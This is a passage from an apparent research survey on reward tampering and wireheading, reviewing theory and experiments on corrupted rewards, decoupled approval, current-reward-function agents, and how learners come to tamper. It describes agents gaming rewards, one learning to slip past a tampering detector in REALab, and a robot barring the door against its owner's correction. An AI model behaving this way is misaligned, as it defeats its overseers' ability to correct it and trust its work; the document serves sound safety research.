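AIXIjs is a JavaScript program that lets people watch approximations of AIXI, the theoretical agent behind the delusion box, move around small grids. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) describes a run in which the agent first searches for a square that dispenses reward. The grid also contains a blue tile that modifies the agent so that everything it receives afterwards carries the maximum reward. The agent plans 6 steps ahead, and as soon as the tile is within that range, it stops searching and heads straight for the tile. After that it does nothing useful, because every action earns the same reward.

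Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, give the size of that maximum. The tile sets every later reward to the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely represent, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. They then built three more tiles to test other points of attack. Their classification has six entries:

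| What the agent changes | Equivalent in the flat | When the change can pay | Demonstrated in AIXIjs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward signal | The counter | Whenever the agent can reach it | Yes |
| Reward function | The program | Whenever the agent can reach it | Yes |
| Observation | The camera's picture | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
| Observation mapping | How the camera turns scenes into pictures | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
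| Belief | The robot's estimate of the dirt | If reward depends on beliefs | No |
| Belief update | The rule for revising that estimate | If reward depends on beliefs | No |

The conditions in the table show how fixing one vulnerability can create another. Suppose a robot avoids the penalty for dirt by closing its eyes. Basing reward on what the robot believes would remove that incentive, because closing its eyes doesn't normally convince it that the dirt has gone. But the robot also has to store that belief, and Majha and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently sophisticated robot could overwrite it or replace the routine that updates it. They are unsure whether a robot that updates its beliefs exactly according to probability theory would have this incentive. Human feedback has no entry in the table because their models assume that the designer fixes the reward function before the agent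 starts.

The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the tile, but all agents that planned far enough ahead used it. These agents chose actions by simulating the consequences, so the runs show only what a planner does with a tampering opportunity it can foresee, not how an agent would discover one it couldn't.

### When the agent sees only the observed reward

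Up to now, it has been clear to an onlooker which squares are tampering squares. The agent may not have that information. In their 2017 paper, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add a corruption function C to the ordinary Markov decision process. If the intended reward in state s is Ṙ(s), the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In most states C_s changes nothing. One example of a corrupt state is a shower where a hypothetical household robot gets maximum reward because the water short-circuits its sensor, so C_s turns every intended reward into 1. The model doesn't specify how the corruption came about, so it covers deliberate tampering, broken sensors and badly written reward functions, such as the one in the boat race.

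When a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower, either the shower is excellent or it is worthless and the sensor is faulty. Returning to the shower doesn't help the robot tell which, because it can observe the shower's reward only while in the shower, where a fault would affect every reading.

Everitt and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. It assumes that rewards are evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and that any intended reward function can occur with any corruption function. A policy's *regret* is how much less total intended reward it earns than the best policy for an agent that knows both functions. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

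The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the intended reward of every state is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its intended rewards from the two worlds add up to t over t steps. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to spend in two rooms, one worth 1 per step and the other 0, and its observations don't reveal which is which. If it stays in one room, its regret is 0 in one world and 100 in the other. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 50 in both, and no plan can guarantee a lower regret than that.

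The theorem allows any corruption at all, but Everitt and colleagues show that milder conditions may not be enough to protect an agent that treats observed reward as evidence of the intended reward and tries to maximize the latter. They limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent move freely and stay where it likes, and make good states common. Under these conditions, they construct a family of worlds in which both this agent and one that maximizes observed reward lose up to 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. For n = 25, that is 0.96 out of a possible 1.

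Two corrupt states are enough to mislead an evidence-using agent, even one with the right goal. After observing every state, the agent settles on a favourite. The family of possible worlds includes one that produces the same observations, but in which that favourite is the worst state and another state is the best. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it goes to its favourite in both. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often such worlds occur.

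In the shorter conference version, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested simple learners on a grid. Goal squares gave a reward of 0.9, empty squares gave 0.1, and one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.009 in intended reward. Another agent first visited every square and then picked one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold. Its observed reward was about the same, but its intended reward was between 0.67 and 0.77 across three thresholds. This variation is probably due to chance, since all three thresholds selected the same squares.

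Quantilisation adds no information about which square is corrupt. It works because good squares outnumber corrupt ones, but a run can still end on the corrupt square. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, the average loss is below about 0.06 per step.

### What information from other states adds

The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of learning *decoupled*, because the agent can learn the reward of one state while in another. Their smallest example has two states, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

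| Type of learning | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | Possible intended rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) only |

The ordinary learner can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both reports to be false. The decoupled learner can conclude that the true answer is (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt.

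With at most q corrupt states, an agent that can reach every state can learn all the intended rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case it takes the majority report. If q is 2, for example, it needs five reports, of which at most two are wrong. An ordinary learner gets only one report of each state's reward, from that state itself, so it meets the condition for a state only if the designer can guarantee that the state is safe or that there is no corruption anywhere.

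The vote relies on the assumption that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This is reasonable for a wet sensor, but less so for an owner with mistaken views about showers, who would give the same wrong answer in every room. Cross-checking cannot reveal corruption that is consistent across all states.

### Inferring preferences doesn't prevent wireheading

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent work together to maximize the person's reward function. Only the person knows that function, so the agent infers it from the person's actions. Some AI safety researchers argued that such an agent wouldn't wirehead, because it uses its observations only as evidence and gains nothing by corrupting them. Everitt and colleagues built a counterexample with two states, which can be pictured as a study and a bathroom.

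The robot can go to either room for certain, or it can wait. If it waits in the bathroom, the owner tries to influence what happens next with one of two gestures, "leave" or "stay". The robot always sees "stay", and it ends up in the study half the time. Two hypotheses fit:

- The owner prefers the study and is gesturing "leave", which works half the time. Something in the bathroom makes the robot misread the gesture.
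- The owner prefers the bathroom and is gesturing "stay", which works half the time. The robot reads the gesture correctly.

Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so waiting longer won't help the robot tell which is true. The robot considers correct perception more likely than corruption and concludes that the owner prefers the bathroom. It then stays there and never waits for the owner again. If the owner prefers the study, the robot's regret is maximal.

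The robot in this example ends up in a room where all the evidence favours that room, much like a reward learner in the shower, although it isn't trying to deceive itself. The voting condition explains this, because the owner's gestures have no effect in the study. The robot therefore learns nothing there about which room the owner prefers, and its only evidence comes from the corrupt room.

### Asking about one action while taking another

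A designer who cannot provide reports from several states can instead decouple feedback from actions, as *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. The supervisor rates how desirable the queried action is, including its long-term effects, so the agent can maximize the next rating without looking further ahead.

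Suppose the supervisor rates cleaning 0.6 and pressing the lever 0, and each press adds 1 to the rating that arrives at that moment. If the robot always asks about the action it takes, it receives 0.6 for cleaning and 1 for the lever, so it learns to press. Now suppose it presses with probability p and chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes. The average rating is then 0.6 + p for cleaning and p for the lever, so cleaning stays ahead by 0.6 however often the robot presses. The learning algorithm doesn't credit the increase to pressing, because pressing raises both averages equally.

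Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for corruption that adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the agent asks about. Their policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, makes the same average update as it would without corruption. Their version of Q-learning recovers the correct differences between ratings if it corrects for asking about some actions more often than others. Neither result requires the supervisor to recognize tampering.

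They tested both methods in REALab, a simulated 3D world with no protected reward channel. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. In the test task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode.

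An episode counts as tampering if the stored and observed values ever differ by more than 10. An agent can knock into the blocks by accident, so the useful comparison is with an agent trained on secure reward, which disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean intended return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
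| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents that learned from ordinary approval gathered apples, but grabbed a block if they passed one. Most of the fall in tampering therefore came from switching to approval, which gives an agent no reason to seek out blocks. Decoupling removed much of the opportunistic tampering that remained. The comparison with the standard agent somewhat overstates the benefit of approval, because the simulated supervisor was a network already trained on the secure reward. Most results are averages over only two training runs.

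The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shuffle the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Penalizing detected tampering leaves the incentive to tamper in place and rewards the agent for finding a method that the detector misses.

Decoupled approval can fail when the corruption depends on the question. Suppose pressing the lever adds 1 only to ratings of the lever, as if each press briefly persuaded the supervisor that levers are good. Questions about cleaning still bring 0.6, while questions about the lever bring an average of p, the fraction of the time the robot presses it. The lever is therefore rated higher than cleaning once the robot presses it more than 60% of the time. A robot that starts above that rate would learn to press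 even more, while one that starts below it would learn to stop.

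## Agents that judge tampering by the goals they have now

Decoupled approval changes the feedback the robot learns from. Another approach leaves the feedback and the lever unchanged and changes how the robot compares plans. If a plan would alter the robot's reward, the robot can score the resulting future by the altered reward or by its current reward function.

Suppose the robot can predict what each plan will do to the floor and to its counter. One kind of planner adds up the predicted counter readings. With γ = 0.9, pressing the lever forever scores 10 and cleaning forever scores 6, so this planner presses. A second kind ignores the counter and runs its present reward program on the predicted pictures of the floor. No dirt disappears while the robot presses, so the program outputs 0 at every step and pressing forever is worth 0. Cleaning forever is still worth 6, and pressing once before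 cleaning is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so this planner cleans.

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. In their notation, a standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t, so it scores each state with the reward function in force at that time. An agent that optimizes its current reward function at time k instead maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), so it scores every later state with the function it has at time k.

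### What the planner expects its later self to do

An agent that judges changes by its current utility function can still choose badly if it fails to foresee how a change would affect its own behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) separates the question of which utility function the agent judges by from the question of whether it foresees these effects. At each step, the agent in the paper's model picks an action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. A utility function here gives a score from 0 to 1 to a history of actions and observations. The agent can make any change at any time without penalty. Real agents can do less, but an agent that rejects every possible change would also reject them if fewer were available.

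Suppose the robot can clean and, in the same step, install a program that outputs 1 whatever happens. Afterwards every action looks equally good to it, and it stops cleaning. The paper compares three agents, which value this option differently:

| Agent | Function that scores later steps | What it expects to do after the change | Keep the program | Install the new one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
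| Hedonistic | The one in force by then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Go on cleaning | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Stop cleaning | 6 | 0.6 |

No policy is better for the hedonistic agent than installing the constant program, which gives it 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent can get. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, but it might do so by accident, for instance by damaging its own computer.

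The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. To see why, suppose the agent could install a policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing this policy has a lower expected value than keeping one that always chooses well. An optimal agent therefore won't install it, and the same argument applies at the next step.

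The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way. This is useful to a designer, who would find it hard to write a penalty that blocked all the bad changes without blocking good ones. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for events that never happen.

The theorem also implies that a realistic agent will protect whatever goal it has. If its utility function values a history by the last reward received, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would refuse to swap that function for another and would press the lever to satisfy it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess player that finds a bug in its text interface. A realistic player would not use the bug to set its own utility to 1, because it would then play worse chess. But the theorem doesn't rule out its tampering with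 the chess program to make it report wins.

The planner that runs its present program on predicted pictures has the same weakness. It doesn't pull the lever, but if it can show the camera a film of dirt vanishing, the program will output 1 at every step, so the planner values showing the film at 10. Judging by the present reward function removes the incentive to replace the function or override its output, but not the incentive to falsify its input.

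### Scoring the modelled world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) deals with false inputs by computing utility from the states of a world model, which the agent infers from its history of actions and observations. If the history leaves several states possible, the agent weights the utility of each by its probability. A robot built this way remembers starting the film, so its model still contains the dirt behind the picture, and the film gives it no utility.

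The history must include the agent's actions as well as its observations. Otherwise the agent couldn't take into account that one of its own actions had blocked its view.

In the first of Hibbard's two small examples, the world has three on/off variables that run through a cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance at each step of breaking the pattern. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box that lets it write its own observations. The agent can infer that a third variable exists, because two on/off variables have only four combinations, too few for a cycle of seven. It can also tell that the world keeps running while the box is on, because when it switches the box off, the cycle has usually moved on by the right number of steps.

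Guessing the hidden variable blindly scores 0.5 on average. To do better, the agent has to watch the other two variables, because every unseen step adds a chance that it will lose its place in the cycle, so it does not use the box. In the second example, the agent has to predict a visible variable that can change only at every fourth step. It scores 0.875 on average if it watches and 0.5 if it uses the box.

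Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples and not a general proof. They also depend on the agent's need for information. If the world were perfectly predictable and the agent had already learned it, further observations would be useless to the agent, and it would have no reason to avoid the box or to use it.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) find that the reward function must also be able to interpret the internal code in which an agent stores its beliefs. Suppose a robot's code uses the pair (0.9, 0.1) to mean that the floor is probably clean. If further training reverses the order of the two numbers, the old reward function will reward the robot for believing that the floor is dirty. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist changes to its predictive model, unless its reward function changes to match. The reward function may also misinterpret some beliefs from the start, and the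 agent can then gain reward by coming to hold those beliefs. The agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or its beliefs will contain no information about it.

A designer can combine the two ideas by having the agent judge its predicted beliefs with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, neither kind of reward tampering is an instrumental goal for a variant of this agent that also ignores later changes to the reward function and the predictive model. The designer still has to find a good reward function.

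### When the owner wants to change the program

An agent that protects its goal from its own tampering may also protect it from its owner. Suppose the owner will arrive after the present step to install a program that rewards tidying books instead of cleaning. The robot can clean until then, or it can spend the step barring the door and clean undisturbed afterwards. By its present program, the two plans are worth:

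| How the robot plans | Clean and let the owner in | Bar the door, then clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the later program into account | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Ignores the later program | 6 | 5.4 |

The first robot foresees that it will stop cleaning once it has the new program, so it bars the door to keep the owner out. The second robot plans as if it will go on cleaning no matter what the owner does. It therefore sees no benefit in barring the door and lets the owner in. Once the new program is running, the robot plans according to it and tidies the books.

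Everitt and colleagues call these two variants "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time inconsistency, which means that an agent's preferred plan changes when its reward function changes. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

The considering agent is the same as the 2016 paper's realistic agent, and the ignoring agent makes the same calculation as the ignorant agent. The 2016 paper treated indifference to self-modification as a defect because it allows accidents, but the later paper uses it, adapting an idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt.

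The ignoring robot can still break its reward program by accident. Suppose mopping next to its computer would let the robot clean slightly more and earn 0.61 on that step, but would short-circuit the reward program and stop the robot from ever cleaning again. The ignoring robot values this plan at 0.61 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.01 and prefers it to ordinary cleaning, which it values at 6. The considering robot values the plan at 0.61. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

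Ignoring future changes has other drawbacks. The robot won't prepare for the owner's visit, and it may pile the books in a corner to clean the shelves, then have to put them back an hour later. But an ignoring agent is simpler to program because it doesn't have to predict its later reward functions. A considering agent has to work backwards from the last time step and calculate what each later version of itself would do under each possible reward function.

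Common learning algorithms may already tend toward one type or the other. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, and Everitt and colleagues suggest it may be naturally ignoring. SARSA, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, and some versions of it may be naturally considering.

The incentive results for both variants also depend on two conditions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If a neighbour lends a better vacuum cleaner only to robots whose code forbids scratching the floor, for example, the robot has a reason to edit its code. The function must also score states of the world and not its own later versions. For the considering agent, reward functions must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter its function just to learn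 from the owner's reaction.

These agents have reason to resist learning in general, not only correction. Everitt and colleagues (2016) note that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns would want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It might also remove its tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from both papers that an agent treats the people who specify and enforce its goal as part of the environment to shape, and so has an incentive to modify them if they stand in its way. This fits the considering robot that bars the door, but not the ignoring robot, which gains nothing by influencing the owner's update as long as the conditions hold.

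Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates to it. "Corrigibility" means an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Hudson's method predicts the reward that would follow if the agent could prevent updates without giving anything up, and makes the agent pursue this predicted reward short-sightedly. In the flat, both plans would then get the scores in the lower row of the table, so the robot would have no reason to bar the door. Hudson shows that the resulting goals perform optimally among corrigible ones and discourage deliberate self-modification. They also produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, when he applied the method through prompts, in language models.

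### Treating corrections as evidence

An ignoring agent accepts corrections because it leaves them out of its plans. A designer might prefer an agent that expects to be corrected and plans accordingly. Everitt and colleagues described two designs for such an agent in 2021.

One approach, which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also uses, treats the owner's feedback as evidence about the intended reward. The robot then has no reason to bar the door, because the owner's visit will help it find out what it should be doing. In another approach, the robot works out what its program would have become if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as going to the owner and waiting. It then pursues the goal that program would have given it, which nothing it actually does to the owner can change.

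Under conditions like those above, either agent would influence the feedback only to make it more informative. This can still be harmful, since an agent could get more information by forcibly interrogating its owner. The first agent also needs an account of how feedback relates to the intended reward. The designer has to supply this account, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the relation from data. If the account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. The second agent may ignore a correction that the owner wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

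Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, develop a version in which the evidence is ordinary reward. They want people to be able to control an agent by rewarding it, without writing a utility function in terms of the agent's internal code. In their model, the agent takes a single action that leads to a state s, and a person with the true utility function u* gives a single reward, u*(s). The agent's sensor may distort this reward before the agent observes it.

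The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B predicts the state that will follow an action and the reward the agent will observe there. C gives a probability to each candidate for the true utility function. After observing a reward, the agent rules out every candidate that assigns that state a value different from the observed reward.

Learning in this way doesn't stop the agent from wireheading. Suppose a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and has two candidate utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. The first, with a probability of 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second, with a probability of 1/3, assigns 1. If the agent lost and jammed its sensor at 1, the observed reward would rule out the first candidate. The agent would then be certain that losing was the goal, and would expect a utility of 1. The neutral position has an expected utility of 0, so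 the agent loses on purpose. In general, every candidate that survives an observation agrees with the observed reward, so maximizing expected utility after learning is the same as maximizing observed reward.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions. An action is allowed only if, in every state it might lead to, both sets of beliefs give the same probability to each possible reward:

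B(r | s) = C(r | s).

If the agent jams the sensor and loses, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B but only 1/3 under C, so the agent is not allowed to do this. It is allowed to lose with a working sensor, because the probabilities under B and C are then the same. But losing this way has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, among allowed actions, an action's value is its expected utility under the agent's current beliefs about the candidate utility functions. The formula doesn't include observed reward. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't choose an action to shift its beliefs in a direction it already foresees. They compare this to opening a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't convince anyone that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

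The agent doesn't need a list of tampering actions, but it can still tamper in some cases. In the neutral position both candidates give 0, so the agent is allowed to jam the sensor at 0 there. Everitt and Hutter don't expect it to do this often, since tampering usually takes deliberate effort and brings it no benefit. They also assume that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, which would not be true of the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower.

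The design was tested in a world with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions (accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3). There were ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, and the agent could go directly to any state. An ordinary reward learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent worked out its beliefs about the candidates from two states known to have accurate sensors. Under most settings, it was allowed to move only to states with an accurate sensor.

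This confirms that the calculation works when the agent knows exactly what every action does, but it provides little evidence about an agent that has to learn what its actions do. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend the design to a series of actions, and whether the theorem still holds if the two sets of beliefs agree only approximately.

### What the planner has to get right

All these agents need to predict the consequences of tampering. Hibbard (2013) replies in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail seriously in ways much simpler than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about gross errors, but a robot could have an excellent model of floors and furniture and still be wrong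 about its own camera, which would be enough for it to mistake the film for a clean flat.

The designer also has to state the goal in terms of a model the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as names, images or measurements, to match against whatever its model contains. In one of his examples, utility is 1 if a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to identify both the man and his health. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, but his two examples test only descriptions that fit a single variable exactly.

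Even with a correct goal and model, the planner may choose imperfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the 2016 theorem doesn't extend to agents whose choices are slightly worse than the best available. Suppose the robot tolerates any loss of up to 0.01 in total discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, a change that will stop it from cleaning after 61 steps lowers that total, as calculated today, by 6 × 0.9⁶¹, or about 0.0097. The robot may therefore accept the change, even though it will no longer do the job it was built for after step 61.

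If ε is the largest error in a single choice, the worst possible loss of future value, measured at step t, is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, capped at 1/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches the cap of 10 at step 67. It grows faster with stronger discounting (a smaller γ).

Errors in what the agent knows don't grow this way. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, its loss is at most 0.2 at any time. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents will perform as badly as the worst case. Their model allows unlimited self-modification and includes no human correction, and they see the result as a reason to study corrigibility.

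The next section covers whether training produces a planner that judges by its present goals, but a designer can also build that rule into the training process. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) treats each new experience as a possible modification of the agent. When the observed reward differs enough from what the agent predicted, the method simulates two short training runs, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's present estimates of reward and value. The agent discards the experience if training on it would produce the lower-scoring policy.

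The tests used four gridworlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and three simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm could collect a one-time bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Ordinary learners exploited such loopholes. Over ten runs of each experiment, agents with the filter did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward. If the agent's estimates of the intended return are never wrong by more than ε, the policy forecast with an accepted experience is at most 2ε worse than the policy forecast without it.

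The agents had help with both the goal and the world model. They first learned from data without reward hacking. In the gridworlds, this data came from versions with the loophole removed. In the main experiments, the method also used the true rules of each world to score the two policies. For a gridworld with a bucket that made every square look like a watered tomato, the researchers supplied a model without the illusion.

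The filter evaluates new rewards using old values, so it could also block a legitimate change of task. If the owner of a cleaning robot started rewarding it for tidying books, the filter would predict a policy that cleaned less, score that policy lower and discard the new rewards.

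## How a learning agent comes to tamper, or never does

Most learners have no such filter, so the reward from an accidental press makes another press more likely. Whether and how soon the robot switches from cleaning to pressing depends on how it learns and how often it happens to try the lever.

### Nine presses

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken partway toward a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the robot moves its estimates a tenth of the way each time (a *step size* of 0.1) and ignores later rewards (γ = 0). It has cleaned long enough to value cleaning at 0.6, and it values the lever at 0.

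The first press raises the lever's estimate to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. Each press closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so after n presses the estimate is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

This comes to 0.57 after eight presses and 0.61 after nine. Until the ninth press, the robot presses only when it explores, meaning that it takes a random action instead of the one with the higher estimate. If exploration makes it press on 5% of steps, nine presses take about 180 steps. After that, it presses on 95% of steps and cleans only when it explores. The owner's only warning would have been an occasional press during the first 180 steps.

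This never happens without exploration, and exploration that fades can have nearly the same effect as none. If the 5% chance shrinks by 1% of its current value at every step, the robot makes only five presses on average over its whole run, and it reaches nine in fewer than one run in ten.

The more a Q-learner values future reward, the longer it takes to learn that the lever is better. The robot needs 27 presses with γ = 0.9 and 48 with γ = 0.99. Its starting estimate of 0 for the lever leaves out the value of the cleaning it could do after a press, so it has to learn that too. By contrast, a planner that values future reward more will travel further to reach a lever.

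Random exploration finds tampering sooner if there are many ways to tamper. Everitt and colleagues (2017) give an example in which one action leads to an honest state with an observed reward just below 1, and every other action leads to a corrupt state with an observed reward of exactly 1. A learner that explores at random spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, however much it explores, because it estimates a higher reward there and most random actions lead there too.

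### Why rare actions are learned so slowly

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the robot has a single parameter θ and presses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a formula known as the sigmoid. Its mean reward per step is 0.6 + 0.4p. The method raises θ in proportion to how much this would raise the mean reward, which is 0.4 × p(1 − p). A small change in θ in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together, these give

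dp/dt = 0.4 × (p(1 − p))².

The robot starts with odds of o = (1 − p)/p against pressing and takes (o − 1/o + 2 ln o)/0.4 units of time to reach p = ½. With a step size of 1, a unit of time is roughly one step.

| Starting probability of pressing | Time to reach one half | Multiple of the time from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 33 | 1 |
| 1% | 270 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 2,532 | 76 |
| 0.01% | 25,044 | 754 |

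The probability of a press, p, enters the equation twice because it affects both how often the algorithm has a press to reinforce and how much each press changes the policy. When p is small, both are small. If the algorithm compares each reward with the average, one press raises p from 0.1% to about 0.15%, or from 10% to about 13%. Starting from 0.1%, p stays below 1% for nearly 90% of the waiting time.

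The equation describes average updates, so a single run can do worse or better. If the robot has a 0.1% chance of pressing at each step, it has a 37% chance of going 1,000 steps without pressing.

Learning the task can also make tampering less likely. Suppose the robot can also idle, which brings no reward, and it cleans on 80% of steps, idles on 18% and presses on 2%. Its mean reward is 0.5. Pressing brings 0.5 more than this mean and cleaning only 0.1 more, but the robot cleans forty times as often as it presses, so the parameter for cleaning rises eight times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of pressing falls, even though pressing brings the most reward.

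*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows the same effect with two starting policies that each give one action a 94% probability. If the best action starts at 5% and a third action at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If these two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves toward the third action, and the best action loses probability before it gains any. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and note that the delay can be exponentially long. They propose a method that gives more weight to actions that are both improbable and better than average, and they prove that it removes the trap in simple problems. The method doesn't distinguish tampering from useful skills, so it should speed up the discovery of both when they are improbable.

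An AI that first learns to complete a task honestly may still learn to tamper later. The forum post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (July 2026), by the research group Geodesic, simulates an AI that can complete a task honestly for an average reward of 0.8 or use a hack that always earns 1. If the two start out equally likely, the AI learns the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the AI learns the honest solution first, and a short training run would end there. With more updates, its policy shifts toward the hack. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in this model, training on average updates always reaches the highest reward eventually. When the simulation instead draws a small batch of attempts for each update, even a favourable start sometimes fails, because the AI happens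 to try the hack early and then builds on it.

### A planner needs no first press

A planner with a model of where its reward comes from can work out what tampering is worth without trying it. If the robot has read its own wiring diagram, it can calculate, before it has touched the lever, that pressing forever is worth 10 and cleaning forever is worth 6. The result doesn't depend on how often it has pressed the lever in the past.

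The planner will predict reward from pulling the lever only if its reward model refers to the counter. A robot that has only ever cleaned may have learned instead that reward follows from dirt disappearing, and it would then predict a reward of 0 for the lever. Cohen and colleagues call these the proximal and distal models, and they expect an advanced agent to test them against each other. Researchers have long disagreed about whether training produces an agent that cares about reward at all.

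### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained by reinforcement learning won't, by default, care mainly about reward. His reason is that the algorithm responds to a reward by strengthening whatever computation came before it. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a can. Just before the reward, its network was processing things like the position of the trash and the movement of its arm, so training strengthens the links between seeing trash and grabbing it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them.

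Later the robot learns that a button triggers these updates. It can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often. But training has never strengthened a tendency to choose actions because they lead to updates, so the prediction gives it no reason to press. It even has a reason not to press, because if it came to care about the button, it would stop putting trash away, which is bad by its present values. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead.

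He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward.

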